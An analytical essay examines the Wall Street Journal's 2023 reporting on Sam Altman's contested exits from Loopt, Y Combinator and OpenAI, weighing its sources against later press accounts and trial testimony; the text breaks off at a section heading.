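# The Wall Street Journal's December 2023 investigation of Sam Altman's earlier ousters

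## What the Journal reported and how it was sourced

The Wall Street Journal published its investigation, "Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets", on 24 December 2023. Deepa Seetharaman, Keach Hagey, Berber Jin and colleagues examined how Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, had come through conflicts with senior colleagues at three organisations. They concluded that the conflicts resembled one another and that powerful friends had helped him come out ahead. The article appeared five weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and the board had still not publicly explained its decision in detail.

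Altman was born in 1985 and left Stanford University after two years. In 2005 he co-founded Loopt, whose phone app showed people where their friends were, and he ran it until the financial company Green Dot bought it for $43.4 million in March 2012. One of Loopt's early backers was Y Combinator, a startup investor and training programme that the married couple Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston had co-founded. Graham picked Altman to run Y Combinator in 2014, and Altman stayed as president until 2019.

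By then Altman also had OpenAI to look after, a nonprofit he had co-founded in December 2015. He became its chief executive in 2019. OpenAI later set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation and could remove the chief executive.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. Their statement, which *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) reproduces in part, accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Brockman, who lost his place as chairman the same day, protested publicly. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*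 (O'Brien, 2023) quotes him as "shocked and saddened". Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and D'Angelo was the only previous member still on the board.

### The claim of a pattern

The Journal's claim has four steps. Colleagues complain that Altman misleads people or neglects his job, and someone with authority over him decides what to do about it. Influential allies then take his side, and he moves to a stronger position than the one he nearly lost.

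| Organisation | Who complained | Who decided, and what | Who helped | Where Altman went next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopt | Senior employees, who went to the board twice | The board kept him | Sequoia Capital, a venture firm, helped arrange the sale to Green Dot | Y Combinator, which he led from 2014 |
| Y Combinator | Partners who had lost faith in him | The firm's leaders asked him to resign, and he agreed | Nobody reversed the decision, and few outsiders learned the reason | OpenAI, as chief executive |
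| OpenAI | Sutskever and other senior executives | The board dismissed him | Investors, Microsoft and most of the staff | Back to the same job, with a new board |

The three episodes match less closely than a one-line summary of the article would suggest. Only the OpenAI episode follows the four steps in order. Loopt's board never removed Altman, so "dodging bullets" is a fair description of what happened there, but two years passed between the company's sale and his appointment as head of Y Combinator. The phrase is a poor description of what happened at Y Combinator, where he did leave and no friend got him his job back. His stronger position, at OpenAI, also came before the complaint, since Y Combinator's partners resented the time he was already giving to OpenAI. Even at OpenAI, Altman's return in November 2023 required him to stay off the board for the time being and accept an outside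 inquiry.

The complaints also vary. In the last episode of The Wall Street Journal's podcast series *Artificial* (2024), from 14 January 2024, Seetharaman, Hagey and Jin retell the investigation. Jin described Y Combinator partners who thought Altman was an absent leader, busy with his own brand at the firm's expense. He then called the trouble at Loopt "a similar issue", but described a charge of dishonesty, saying employees had told the board that Altman had a loose relationship with the truth. Absence and dishonesty are different failings, so whether the same thing happened three times depends on which complaint is meant. The article does connect the two in places. It reported that Loopt employees also objected to Altman's side projects, and that on his way out of Y Combinator he announced a new title that the partners had not agreed to give him.

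### Named and unnamed witnesses

The reporters interviewed dozens of people: executives, engineers, investors, friends of Altman's, and his current and former colleagues. Many spoke on condition of anonymity and appear in the article as "people familiar with the matter". The reporters know who these sources are, but readers can't tell from the phrase whether a source attended a meeting, heard about it afterwards, or had a stake in its outcome.

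Some people spoke to the Journal under their own names, including Graham, who was directly involved in the events at Y Combinator. He said that if anyone had "fired" Altman it was Livingston, but he objected to the word because Altman had agreed at once. His account confirms that the firm's leaders wanted Altman to go. For Loopt, the named source was Mark Jacobstein, its former chief operating officer. He said that things Altman imagines tend to become true in his own mind, which he considered a great gift in an ambitious founder but one that can make other people uncomfortable. Jacobstein knew Altman well, but his remarks concern Altman's character and do not establish what employees said to the board, for which the Journal relied on unnamed sources.

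According to The Wall Street Journal's podcast, Altman has said that he recalls no employee complaints at Loopt beyond the yearly review of the chief executive, and that he is a better leader than manager. OpenAI would not make him available for the podcast. A spokesperson pointed instead to the senior leadership team, which had unanimously asked for his return. Sutskever did not respond to the producers. His lawyer said that some accounts of his actions were inaccurate, but the podcast does not report which ones.

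Testimony of this sort is good evidence that a complaint existed. If several people separately describe the same appeal to a board, the simplest explanation is that somebody made it. The testimony is much weaker evidence that the complaint was just. Employees called Altman deceptive, but to settle whether he deceived them, a reader would need the particular statement, proof that it was false, and some reason to think that Altman knew it was false.

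"Dozens" is the total for an article that covers three organisations and most of a career, so a reader cannot tell from it how many people support any one claim. "People familiar with the matter" means only that there were at least two. The Washington Post, in the article discussed below, was more exact and attributed one allegation to three people and another to a single person. Counts like these help a reader decide which parts of a story to trust more.

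Separate publications may also be relying on the same few witnesses. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, an essay about Toner's later public account of the dismissal, gives an example. The New York Times, the New Yorker and the Journal all reported the allegation that, after Toner co-wrote a paper criticising OpenAI, Altman tried to get her off the board by giving one director a false idea of what another thought. The Times cited "people with knowledge of the conversations", the Journal "people familiar with the situation", and the New Yorker a "person familiar with the board's discussions". The essay points out that all of these sources could be Toner and McCauley. The reports also differed in wording. The Journal wrote that Altman had left a misleading perception, while the Times wrote that he told directors McCauley wanted Toner gone, a claim McCauley called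 "absolutely false".

The essay's verdict on the episode is "equivocal", with a slight lean towards Altman, partly because people who could see more of the evidence chose to keep him. That inference looks weak because one of those people was Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. By the essay's own account, he might have seen proof of a lie and still decided that his company was better off with Altman in charge. The point about overlapping sources still holds, and it applies to much of what the press published about OpenAI in those weeks.

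In the podcast, the host asked Toner why the board had dismissed Altman. Citing the inquiry then under way, Toner declined to add to what had already come out, and referred to reports in several outlets of Altman's "manipulative and power hungry behavior" in previous jobs. The programme then turned to the Journal's own findings on those jobs. So a director who had voted for the dismissal relied on press reports to explain it, while reporters relied on people close to the board. None of this was improper, but the Loopt and Y Combinator stories cannot count as wholly independent support for what the board believed, because reporters went looking for them only after the board had acted, and the former colleagues they found already knew what had happened at OpenAI.

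### The Washington Post and the flight from Britain

A month before the Journal's article, the Washington Post broke the news that Altman's exit from Y Combinator was not voluntary. *Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him* (Dwoskin and Tiku, 2023), published on 22 November, reported that Graham had flown from the United Kingdom to San Francisco to remove his protégé in person. Many people now mistakenly credit this detail to the Journal. *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired* (Al-Sibai) correctly attributed it to the Post at the time and described it as a first revelation.

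In the Post's report, as reprinted by Gulf News, three people familiar with the incident described the flight. Two of them and one other person said that Altman had a reputation for absenteeism and for putting his own priorities above his official duties. One person named OpenAI as the largest of those priorities. The Post also described a fund through which Altman and his brother Jack invested in startups he had found through Y Combinator, but treated it as unrelated to his removal. Graham did not respond to the newspaper.

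When Graham did speak, to the Journal, he said that Livingston, his wife, had played the leading part. Both versions can be true, since Graham may have delivered a message that was mostly hers. But they differ on who made the decision, and merging them into a single story attributed to the Journal hides that disagreement.

The Post also published details about OpenAI before the Journal did. Gizmodo summarised a second Post report, from December, in which two people with knowledge of the situation described complaints to the board that Altman was "psychologically abusive" and set employees against each other. The two called the complaints a major factor in his dismissal. By Christmas, the press had already reported his forced exit from Y Combinator, the complaints from inside OpenAI and the quarrel over Toner's paper.

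### What the Journal added

The largest addition was the reporting on Loopt, Altman's first company. Rumours about it had circulated for years, but the Journal reported outright that senior employees had twice asked the board to dismiss him. It also described Sequoia's part in the company's sale, and reported that Altman, while still at Loopt, had done Sequoia a favour by helping it invest in the payments company Stripe, which became one of the most valuable startups of its generation.

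The article quoted Graham on the record about Y Combinator, identified Livingston as the person behind the decision and described the premature announcement. It also showed that the firm had kept the reason for Altman's departure so quiet that Peter Thiel, the first backer of Altman's venture fund, did not know it for years. This secrecy partly explains how OpenAI's directors could work with Altman for so long without hearing of an earlier ouster.

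The Journal's new material on OpenAI mainly concerned Sutskever. It reported that in early October 2023 he had recommended that his fellow directors dismiss Altman, citing roughly twenty occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives. According to the Journal, he was also angry about the promotion of another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, because he saw it as part of Altman's habit of promising the same responsibility to two people. Earlier coverage had tended to attribute that anger to wounded pride. The Journal also reported that McCauley had tried to talk to OpenAI executives without Altman present, and that Altman wanted to know about any contact between the board and his staff.

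In The Wall Street Journal's podcast, Seetharaman summarized the board's experience as a series of paper cuts. No single incident was fatal, but after about twenty-five of them a person notices the pain. The comparison fits the evidence the Journal had gathered and shows why the case was so hard to make in public. Each incident looks trivial or has an innocent explanation when taken alone, and the board had not disclosed any of them.

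The article was part of a longer project. Jin and Hagey had profiled Altman for the Journal in the spring of 2023, in "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader", and that profile grew into Hagey's 2025 biography, *The Optimist*, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. The book keeps the article's theme, and a review in Publishers Weekly calls the Altman it portrays "the ultimate comeback kid". Hagey had more time and space for the book, so it can correct or deepen what the Journal printed. But because she worked on both, the book is a weaker check on the article than another reporter's work would be. Where the two agree, the book counts as a second source only if it draws on a witness or document that the article did not have.

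## Loopt: why two appeals to the board failed

Loopt's app relied on location data that the company bought from mobile phone carriers. Altman co-founded the company at 19 and raised more than $30 million for it. Its investors included Sequoia Capital, Y Combinator and the venture firm New Enterprise Associates, which initially invested $5 million.

Altman was better at making connections than at finding users. According to Audioboom's *SILICON VALLEY KINGMAKER*, which summarises an interview with Hagey, the app won him a meeting with Steve Jobs and a place in the launch of Apple's App Store. But Loopt never attracted enough users to succeed commercially.

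### The complaints

According to the Journal, the senior employees who twice appealed to the board said that the company was in chaos and that Altman kept working on side projects when it needed his attention. They also complained that he told people things that were not true.

Directors can see missed deadlines for themselves, and they can ask a chief executive how he spends his week. Untruthfulness is harder to establish, because the charge often depends on two people's memories of a conversation. Directors also get most of their information about a company from its chief executive, who in this case was the person under suspicion.

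Hagey's biography contains a more specific charge. According to the Publishers Weekly review, Altman narrowly avoided removal over allegations that he helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code in 2009. (Reverse-engineering software means working out from the finished product how it was built.) If true, this would be much more serious than disorganisation or inattention. But the review's single sentence on the allegations leaves out who made them and what the directors concluded. The word "narrowly" suggests that the board came close to removing Altman, which the two requests from employees are not enough to show.

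The date seems to place at least part of the trouble about three years before Loopt's sale, which would mean the board had plenty of time to replace Altman and chose not to. Altman presumably also had a chance to answer the charge before it appeared in print, since he cooperated with the biography, according to Tim Wu's New York Times review, as quoted by the book's publisher.

Mark Jacobstein, Loopt's former chief operating officer, gave a more sympathetic explanation, saying that what Altman imagines "sort of becomes true in his head". He thought this was a strength in a founder, but one that "may or may not lead one to stretch".

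If Jacobstein is right, the employees and Altman could both have been sincere, because a man who has talked himself into believing something is not lying when he repeats it. That partly answers a charge of dishonesty, but it does little to answer a charge of being a bad chief executive. Employees who plan their work around a false statement lose just as much time whether or not their boss believed it. Investors may see the same trait differently, because a founder has to sell a product before it exists and conviction helps him do that.

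### Who tried to remove him

Loopt employees twice asked the board to remove Altman, and the board, which had the power to do it, kept him. Summaries of his career often mistakenly state that the board itself tried twice to remove him. The difference matters because directors who turn against their own chief executive have normally heard his side and rejected it, while a request from employees shows only that they had lost confidence in him. The mistake also makes the events at Loopt seem more like those at OpenAI, where a majority of the directors did vote against Altman.

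Altman's supporters have replied that the attempts at Loopt were not serious, and the New Yorker's 2026 investigation brought that reply to a wide audience. They may well be right about the board's actions, since Altman was never in much danger if the directors never held a vote or looked for a successor. The claim is less convincing about what the employees wanted, because going over a chief executive's head is risky for anyone who hopes to keep working for him, and people who do it again after failing once are probably serious.

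The supporters' reply also fits awkwardly with Altman's statement that he recalls no complaints beyond the yearly review of the chief executive. The supporters accept that something happened but dispute its importance, while Altman does not remember a separate event. The employees may have made their case during such a review, when directors would have been asking for their opinions anyway. What they regarded as an appeal for his dismissal could then have reached Altman as ordinary criticism. This is a guess, but it would explain both versions without anyone having made anything up.

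Some evidence for the story also predates the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman. In 2014, when he had just become president of Y Combinator and few people outside the technology industry had heard of him, Vox hinted at an attempt to remove him from Loopt. The hint is too vague to confirm the details, but it makes it less likely that former colleagues reinterpreted an old grievance in light of the November 2023 crisis.

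### Why a board might keep him

A startup's directors answer to its shareholders, and when venture capital firms have invested, some of the directors usually come from those firms. Employees have no vote on who runs the company. If they distrust the chief executive, directors can treat that as ordinary workplace conflict until it threatens the value of the shares, for example because good engineers are leaving.

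The arithmetic of venture investing also favours founders like Altman. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of ten startups. If nine fail completely and the tenth returns twenty times its money, the fund gets back $100 million on an outlay of $50 million. A steady manager who rescues one of the nine and returns its $5 million raises the total only to $105 million. Investors who think this way will tolerate a good deal of disorder from a founder who might produce the one large success, and they'll see less point in replacing him with someone who would merely run the company properly.

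Paul Graham of Y Combinator, one of Loopt's backers, made such a judgement publicly in 2008, while Altman was still running the company. The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026) quotes him as writing that you could drop Altman on an island of cannibals and "come back in 5 years and he'd be the king". Graham was praising Altman's ability to come out on top, which has little to do with the quality of an app or the happiness of its staff. An investor who believed this about a founder would have been reluctant to take his company away from him.

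A founder's replacement also wants a large block of shares and needs months to learn the business, time that a startup short of users may not have. Altman had raised Loopt's money and brought it to Apple's attention, and a successor could not have counted on inheriting those relationships. Venture firms also compete to invest in the best founders, who tell one another which investors have pushed founders out.

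Directors can also find it hard to tell whether executives who ask for their boss's removal are giving an honest warning or want his job. A cautious director might wait for proof, which leaves the chief executive in place. All of this is inference from how such boards generally work, and the directors may have had a simpler reason, such as looking into the complaints and finding them weak.

### Sequoia, Stripe and the sale to Green Dot

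Altman was worth more to Sequoia than its stake in Loopt. While running Loopt, he did freelance work for the firm that led to his helping with its investment in Stripe. Few things help a venture investor more than finding a company like Stripe before its value is obvious, so Sequoia would want to stay on good terms with Altman whatever became of Loopt.

It also put Sequoia in a different position from Loopt's staff. The employees depended on a single company for their salaries and shares, so they lost out whenever Altman worked elsewhere, while Sequoia owned pieces of many companies and could gain from that work. If the side projects that annoyed the employees included his work for Sequoia, they were asking the board to punish something that benefited one of Loopt's main investors.

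The timing weakens Altman's usefulness to Sequoia as an explanation for the board's decisions. If the 2009 allegation prompted one of the appeals, the board probably dealt with that appeal before Stripe mattered much, because Stripe had barely started. His usefulness better explains the later years and the help he received when Loopt ran out of prospects.

That help was the sale in March 2012 to Green Dot, another company that Sequoia had backed. An investor with stakes in both companies is well placed to introduce them, and venture firms normally help struggling startups find buyers. Loopt had raised more than $30 million and sold for $43.4 million, so even if the investors received all of it, they got back less than one and a half times their money. Venture investors hope for many times their money in return for the risk, so this was disappointing, though far better than losing everything.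 Publishers Weekly describes Loopt as "sold for parts", and the app did not thrive under its new owner.

Loopt's failure to find an audience under Altman doesn't settle whether the employees who wanted him removed were right, since many startups fail under chief executives whom everybody trusts. Altman received about $5 million from the sale and put much of it into Hydrazine Capital, the investment fund he started with his brother Jack the following month. Most of the fund's initial $21 million came from Peter Thiel. Altman had also been a part-time partner at Y Combinator since 2011, before Loopt was sold.

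According to Audioboom's account of Hagey's interview, Altman learned from Loopt that his real talent lay in investing and spotting future trends. The employees who complained about his side projects may have been right that his attention was elsewhere, though he may also have been right that he was most useful outside Loopt. A board that cared only about Loopt should have worried about this, but investors who expected to do business with Altman for decades had less reason to.

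### Loopt in the courtroom

The complaints came up again on 12 May 2026, when Altman testified in Oakland, California, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against him and OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by attacking Altman's honesty. According to The Ringer, Molo said that colleagues at Loopt had tried twice to remove Altman for "deceptive behavior". Molo was right that colleagues had made the attempts. He raised so many examples that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, eventually told him he had made his point and could stop.

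Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes the approach as a combination of testimony from former OpenAI figures and older criticism from Altman's career. The two deserve different weight. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo listed Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, as witnesses who had accused Altman under oath of lying to, misleading or deceiving them. All four knew Altman from OpenAI. The Loopt charge, by contrast, came from Molo himself, and a lawyer can repeat a newspaper's findings in court without adding anything to them. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) quotes Gonzalez Rogers reminding the jury during the same cross-examination that "lawyers' questions are not evidence".

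Altman's side objected to the whole exercise. Outside the courthouse, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called it character assassination, and Altman's lawyers called it "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in a brief, Tech Brew reported. It is fair to call the alleged deception at Loopt unsubstantiated, but there is evidence that people complained about it.

Altman answered in general terms. He told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and when Molo asked whether people had repeatedly called him deceptive and a liar, he conceded that he had heard people say so. He was more forthcoming about his business record. Molo got him to agree that, when he and Musk first discussed creating OpenAI, Musk was one of the country's most respected innovators, while Altman's own attempt to build a company had been only modestly successful.

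## Y Combinator: whether Altman was fired

In *Sam Altman for President*, the February 2014 post announcing that Altman would run Y Combinator, Graham wrote that he began recruiting Altman in 2012, once Altman had become available, and needed more than a year to persuade him. Graham also wrote that he went to Altman whenever he wanted a second opinion on a hard problem.

Altman did well in the job by the usual measures. In an update posted on 8 March, Y Combinator (2019) reported more than 12,000 applications for its latest programme, up 30% from the previous one, and put the combined value of its companies at around $150 billion. The original version of the post also announced that Altman was giving up the presidency. The partners who turned against him worked for a fast-growing firm, unlike the Loopt employees who had complained about him while their company was struggling.

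### The partners' complaints

Much of the absence that the partners resented was time Altman spent on OpenAI, which had some connection to the firm's business. According to Gruber (2026), a Y Combinator offshoot called YC Research gave OpenAI early money in 2016, while Altman was running Y Combinator. Altman could reasonably have seen OpenAI as a project his employer supported, though the partners could just as reasonably have replied that their support did not extend to giving it so much of their president's time.

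The Journal also reported resentment over outside investment funds. Altman had forbidden Y Combinator's partners to run them but did not follow the rule himself. The ban makes sense because partners meet promising startups before other investors do and could keep the best ones for their own funds. The reasoning applies even more to the president, who sees more startups than anyone. Altman already had Hydrazine Capital when he took the job, and he may have thought that a new rule should not apply to an existing fund. Partners who had given up income to comply were unlikely to find that persuasive.

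### The chairman announcement

The New Yorker's investigation, published by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026, gives the fullest account of what happened next. *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man When He*, a post by the technology writer John Gruber on his blog Daring Fireball, reproduces the passage. By 2018, several partners were so frustrated that they complained to Graham. He and Livingston then had what the magazine calls "a frank conversation" with Altman, who agreed to leave, but Graham later began telling people that Altman was resisting in practice. Altman told some partners that he would resign as president and become chairman.

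According to the Journal, Altman proposed becoming Y Combinator's chairman to smooth his exit and announced the change on the firm's website, though the partners had not agreed to it and never did. A chairman usually leads the board and leaves the daily work to others, so an executive who moves up to the post seems to be leaving on good terms.

Y Combinator announced on 8 March 2019 that Altman was stepping down as president, although the New Yorker dates the announcement to May. Somerville (2019), in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, reported for Reuters that day that Altman would remain as chairman, and cited the firm's post. People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator’s President Sam Altman to step down* quotes the post's original wording, "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC".

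The May date probably comes from a different post. On 20 May Altman (2019) announced under his own name that Geoff Ralston, a partner for eight years, was taking over as president. He said he would "of course, remain an advisor", and did not mention a chairmanship. The New Yorker seems to have made the small mistake of combining the two posts. Altman was publicly the incoming chairman in March and described himself only as an adviser ten weeks later, so the plan to make him chairman had probably fallen through in between.

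The March post carried the byline "Y Combinator", and readers had no reason to doubt that the whole firm stood behind it. Someone later edited the sentence about the change of president to say that Altman had "stepped away from any formal position at YC", and later still removed it. A copy from April 2024 still mentions the applications and the market value, but not a change of president.

The title of chairman also appeared elsewhere. In March 2021 Altman and the banker Michael Klein set up AltC Acquisition, a blank-cheque company, which sells shares to the public first and then looks for a business to buy. AltC filed its plans with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 15 March, according to Renaissance Capital's *SPAC AltC Acquisition files for a $1 billion IPO* (2021). A later Renaissance Capital summary, written after AltC had cut the size of its offering, describes Altman as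 "Chairman and former President of Y Combinator". The AltC filing is very likely the 2021 filing that, according to the New Yorker, listed him as chairman.

Altman told the magazine that he did not learn of this until much later. That is possible, since lawyers and bankers assemble these documents and often copy old biographies. But investors in a blank-cheque company have no existing business to judge and rely heavily on the reputations of the people running it, so AltC's founders had more reason than most to check their biographies in the filing. The error also came two years after the partners had rejected the title.

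### Five versions of the departure

| Account | What the founders told Altman | Reason for his departure | How he responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Journal, December 2023 | To resign, at Livingston's instigation | The partners had lost faith in him | Agreed at once, then announced an unapproved chairmanship |
| Graham, May 2024 | To choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI | He could not run Y Combinator while working full-time at OpenAI | Agreed that the firm should find someone else |
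| The New Yorker, April 2026 | A "frank conversation", details not given | The partners mistrusted him | Agreed, then resisted in practice |
| Graham, April 2026 | Nothing that amounted to removal | Not the partners' distrust | Resigned |
| Altman | Nothing that amounted to firing | He wanted to focus more fully on OpenAI | Left without resisting |

Some of these accounts agree more than the dispute over them suggests. The Journal and Graham both give Livingston the leading role, and Graham, the Journal and the New Yorker all describe a conversation with the founders that ended with Altman agreeing to leave. The accounts differ on what the founders were willing to accept and what they already knew about the partners' complaints when they spoke to him.

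### Who could dismiss him

Graham told the New Yorker, "We didn't have the legal power to fire anyone", and said that he and Livingston could only apply moral pressure. Y Combinator's public statements about its structure mostly support him. A few months after becoming president, Altman announced a Board of Overseers that would meet once a year and be responsible for "hiring and firing the YC President". Graham was not on the board. VentureBeat's *YCombinator's board of overseers plucks top execs from Airbnb, Dropbox, others* lists its nine members as Altman, Livingston and seven people from companies that Y Combinator had funded, including Brian Chesky of Airbnb, Drew Houston of Dropbox and the Collison brothers of Stripe.

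On that evidence, Graham had no vote on Altman's future, and Livingston and Altman each had one of nine. The board continued after its launch, since Y Combinator's *Welcome Dominika, John, Domonique, Ben, and Harj* announces a new overseer, Harjeet Taggar. But neither Graham's statements nor the New Yorker's account of the departure mentions the overseers, so they probably never voted on it. Altman had described them in 2014 as "much lighter touch than a board of directors". Also, a blog post does not bind a partnership as a contract does, so the firm's private agreements may have put the legal power elsewhere.

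There is no evidence that Altman was fired, in the sense that someone with the authority to end his job did so against his will. After the Washington Post broke the story in November 2023, some retellings went further than the facts now support. Al-Sibai, for example, wrote that Graham "did the sacking", but Graham seems to have had neither the formal power to fire Altman nor the leading role in his departure.

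People also use "fired" more loosely, for an executive who resigns because influential people at the firm told him to. Graham and Livingston had founded Y Combinator and chosen Altman to run it. If he had refused to resign, he could have forced a vote, but he would then have had to lead partners who knew the founders wanted someone else. In this looser sense, the Journal's account does describe a firing, even though Altman immediately agreed to resign.

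Altman has maintained in public and in recent depositions that Y Combinator never fired him. His testimony under oath adds little weight to the claim, because it is true in the narrow sense of "fired" even if the New Yorker is right about everything else. This part of the dispute is about what the word means, so more evidence about the conversation would not resolve it.

### Whether he could have stayed

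Graham wrote in May 2024 that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Graham wrote, "we (specifically Jessica)" told Altman that Y Combinator should find someone else if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI. If Altman had offered to find a new chief executive for OpenAI instead, Y Combinator's founders would have accepted that too, according to Graham. He said they did not want Altman to leave, "just to choose one or the other".

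If that is accurate, "fired" is misleading even in the loose sense, because Altman could have kept his job by giving up another one. When Graham spoke to the Journal five months earlier, he objected to the word "fired" because Altman had agreed at once. By May he was also arguing that Altman could have kept the presidency.

Read literally, Graham's statement does not fit the dates. It has the founders reacting to the announcement of OpenAI's for-profit arm, which came on 11 March 2019, three days after Y Combinator announced that Altman was stepping down as president. Graham may well mean that Altman had told them about the plan privately, and "announced" would be an easy slip five years later. But the New Yorker places the partners' complaints in 2018 or earlier, so there could have been a conversation that had nothing to do with OpenAI's new structure.

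Altman chose OpenAI, so the founders never had to show that they would have kept him. If he had given up OpenAI instead, he would have had time to do the Y Combinator job properly, which would have answered complaints about his absence. That would not have reassured partners who did not believe what he told them, and his daily presence in the office might have made matters worse. Graham could therefore be right that he and Livingston would have let Altman stay, even if some of the partners would have been dismayed.

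The partners' refusal to make Altman chairman is also easier to explain if they wanted him gone than if they merely wanted him to pick one job. If his second job had been the only difficulty, a post with few daily duties would have been an easy and gracious solution, and the firm could have kept its connection with a man who knew nearly everyone in the industry. The partners may, however, only have wanted to avoid an absent chairman after several years of an absent president, or to give Ralston a free hand.

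The March post announcing Altman as chairman also complicates his claim that he did not resist leaving. He may regard the chairmanship as a normal part of negotiating an exit, and perhaps believed that the founders would approve it. But announcing it before the partners had agreed made it awkward for them to refuse, and Graham reportedly saw Altman's conduct in those months as resistance. Whether seeking another post while agreeing to leave counts as resistance depends partly on how the word is defined. Knowing whether anyone had given Altman reason to think the title was his would help to show if the post was a misunderstanding or an attempt to pressure the partners into agreeing.

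### Whether mistrust was the reason

According to the New Yorker, Graham has been "unambiguous" in private that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him. The magazine also reported that Graham once told Y Combinator colleagues that, before the removal, "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

Within days, Graham publicly denied that the founders had removed Altman because partners distrusted him. He wrote that he kept insisting on this because it was annoying to read false accounts of his own actions, not because he wanted to defend Altman. He also explained the remark about lying. He recalled that after Altman resigned, a partner said that he and some others had been unhappy with how Altman ran the firm. Graham replied that Altman had told the founders the opposite, so he must have been "either out of touch or lying to us".

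This remark is much milder than the one in the magazine, because it concerns a single subject and leaves open the possibility that Altman was simply mistaken. Graham added that every president of Y Combinator tends to report that the partners are happy, that Altman's successor did so too and was also wrong, and that the founders have since learned to ask the partners themselves. The two quotations may come from different conversations, since the New Yorker reports that Graham spoke to "colleagues" and he remembers speaking to one partner. If so, his explanation of one does not account for the other.

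The two accounts also differ on the order of events. The New Yorker reported that several partners complained to Graham before he spoke with Altman. Graham recalls relying on Altman's assurances about the partners until after the resignation. If they had already complained to him, he could hardly have been surprised to learn that they were unhappy. Their mistrust also could not have been his reason for acting unless he knew about it. The accounts disagree about facts, not just wording, and a dated email from 2018 could settle the matter.

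The New Yorker based its account on discussions with several Y Combinator founders and partners, and on "contemporaneous materials". Records from the time are better evidence than memories that people have had seven years to revise. However, the magazine summarizes its sources as indicating that the parting was "not entirely mutual". That is a more cautious claim than saying Altman was removed for mistrust, and it would also be true if the founders had pressed him to choose between two jobs.

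Graham knows his own motives best, but by his own account Livingston was the one who spoke to Altman. What she knew and why she acted therefore matter more than what Graham knew. A partner could have complained to her, and if she had heard more than Graham had, his denial would be honest but incomplete.

Even Graham's version confirms that some partners were unhappy under Altman and that Y Combinator's founders were misinformed about it. Loopt's directors had heard from unhappy employees directly, whereas, by Graham's account, the founders took Altman's word for how the partners felt. There is good evidence that partners distrusted Altman, and the refusal of the chairmanship suggests that this distrust affected how he left. It is less certain that distrust made Livingston and Graham raise the subject of his leaving, because OpenAI was by then demanding enough to be the whole reason.

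### Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI

Graham also has a financial interest in OpenAI, and Gruber criticised the New Yorker for quoting him several times about Altman's trustworthiness without disclosing it. In a second post, from May 2026, Gruber put Y Combinator's holding at about 0.6% of the company, which is worth just over $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. The percentage is second-hand, from an unnamed person who knows several of OpenAI's investors, but Altman confirmed the holding itself at the Musk trial. Tech Brew reported that he admitted having an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator's investment. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, had raised the same point in December 2023, when he called Altman's claim to hold no equity in OpenAI "only half the truth".

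Gruber is right that readers should have known. He probably goes too far in writing that Graham personally has billions of dollars at stake, because the $5 billion belongs to Y Combinator and its funds, and Graham's share is not public. But even a fiftieth would be about $100 million, enough to give anyone a reason to avoid damaging OpenAI's chief executive.

This financial interest is a reason to treat Graham's public denials with some caution. If he made the private remarks attributed to him, it also makes them more credible, because they went against that interest. But it does not explain his whole record on the subject. He told the Journal that his wife had wanted Altman to go, which did not help Altman five weeks after OpenAI's board had dismissed him. In April 2026 he wrote repeatedly about what he and Livingston had done and why. As Daring Fireball points out, he did not say that he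 considers Altman honest, although that was the question in the New Yorker's headline.

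## OpenAI: the complaints, the allies and the return

Sutskever's roughly twenty examples of Altman misleading people went back years, but his anger over Jakub Pachocki's promotion to director of research was recent. He saw the promotion as another case of Altman promising one job to two people. Altman has said that he runs OpenAI in a "dynamic" way and sometimes gives people a leadership role for a while before hiring someone else to fill it. Both descriptions could fit the same events, so whether Altman was being flexible or deceitful depends on what he told Sutskever and Pachocki at the time.

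Sutskever addressed this under oath on 1 October 2025, when lawyers for both sides questioned him in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he told OpenAI's lawyer that Altman had given him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Sutskever was party only to his own dealings with Altman, so Pachocki would have to confirm what Altman told Pachocki.

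Sutskever also confirmed the Journal's main claim about him. He had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. One of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever replied, "Termination." He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

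The testimony makes Pachocki's promotion look less important, because Sutskever was already considering Altman's removal, though the promotion may have hardened his view. He said he had been considering it for at least a year but had thought it impossible while most of the board was obviously friendly to Altman. Then Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left the board in 2023, and nobody replaced them.

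### How much came from Murati

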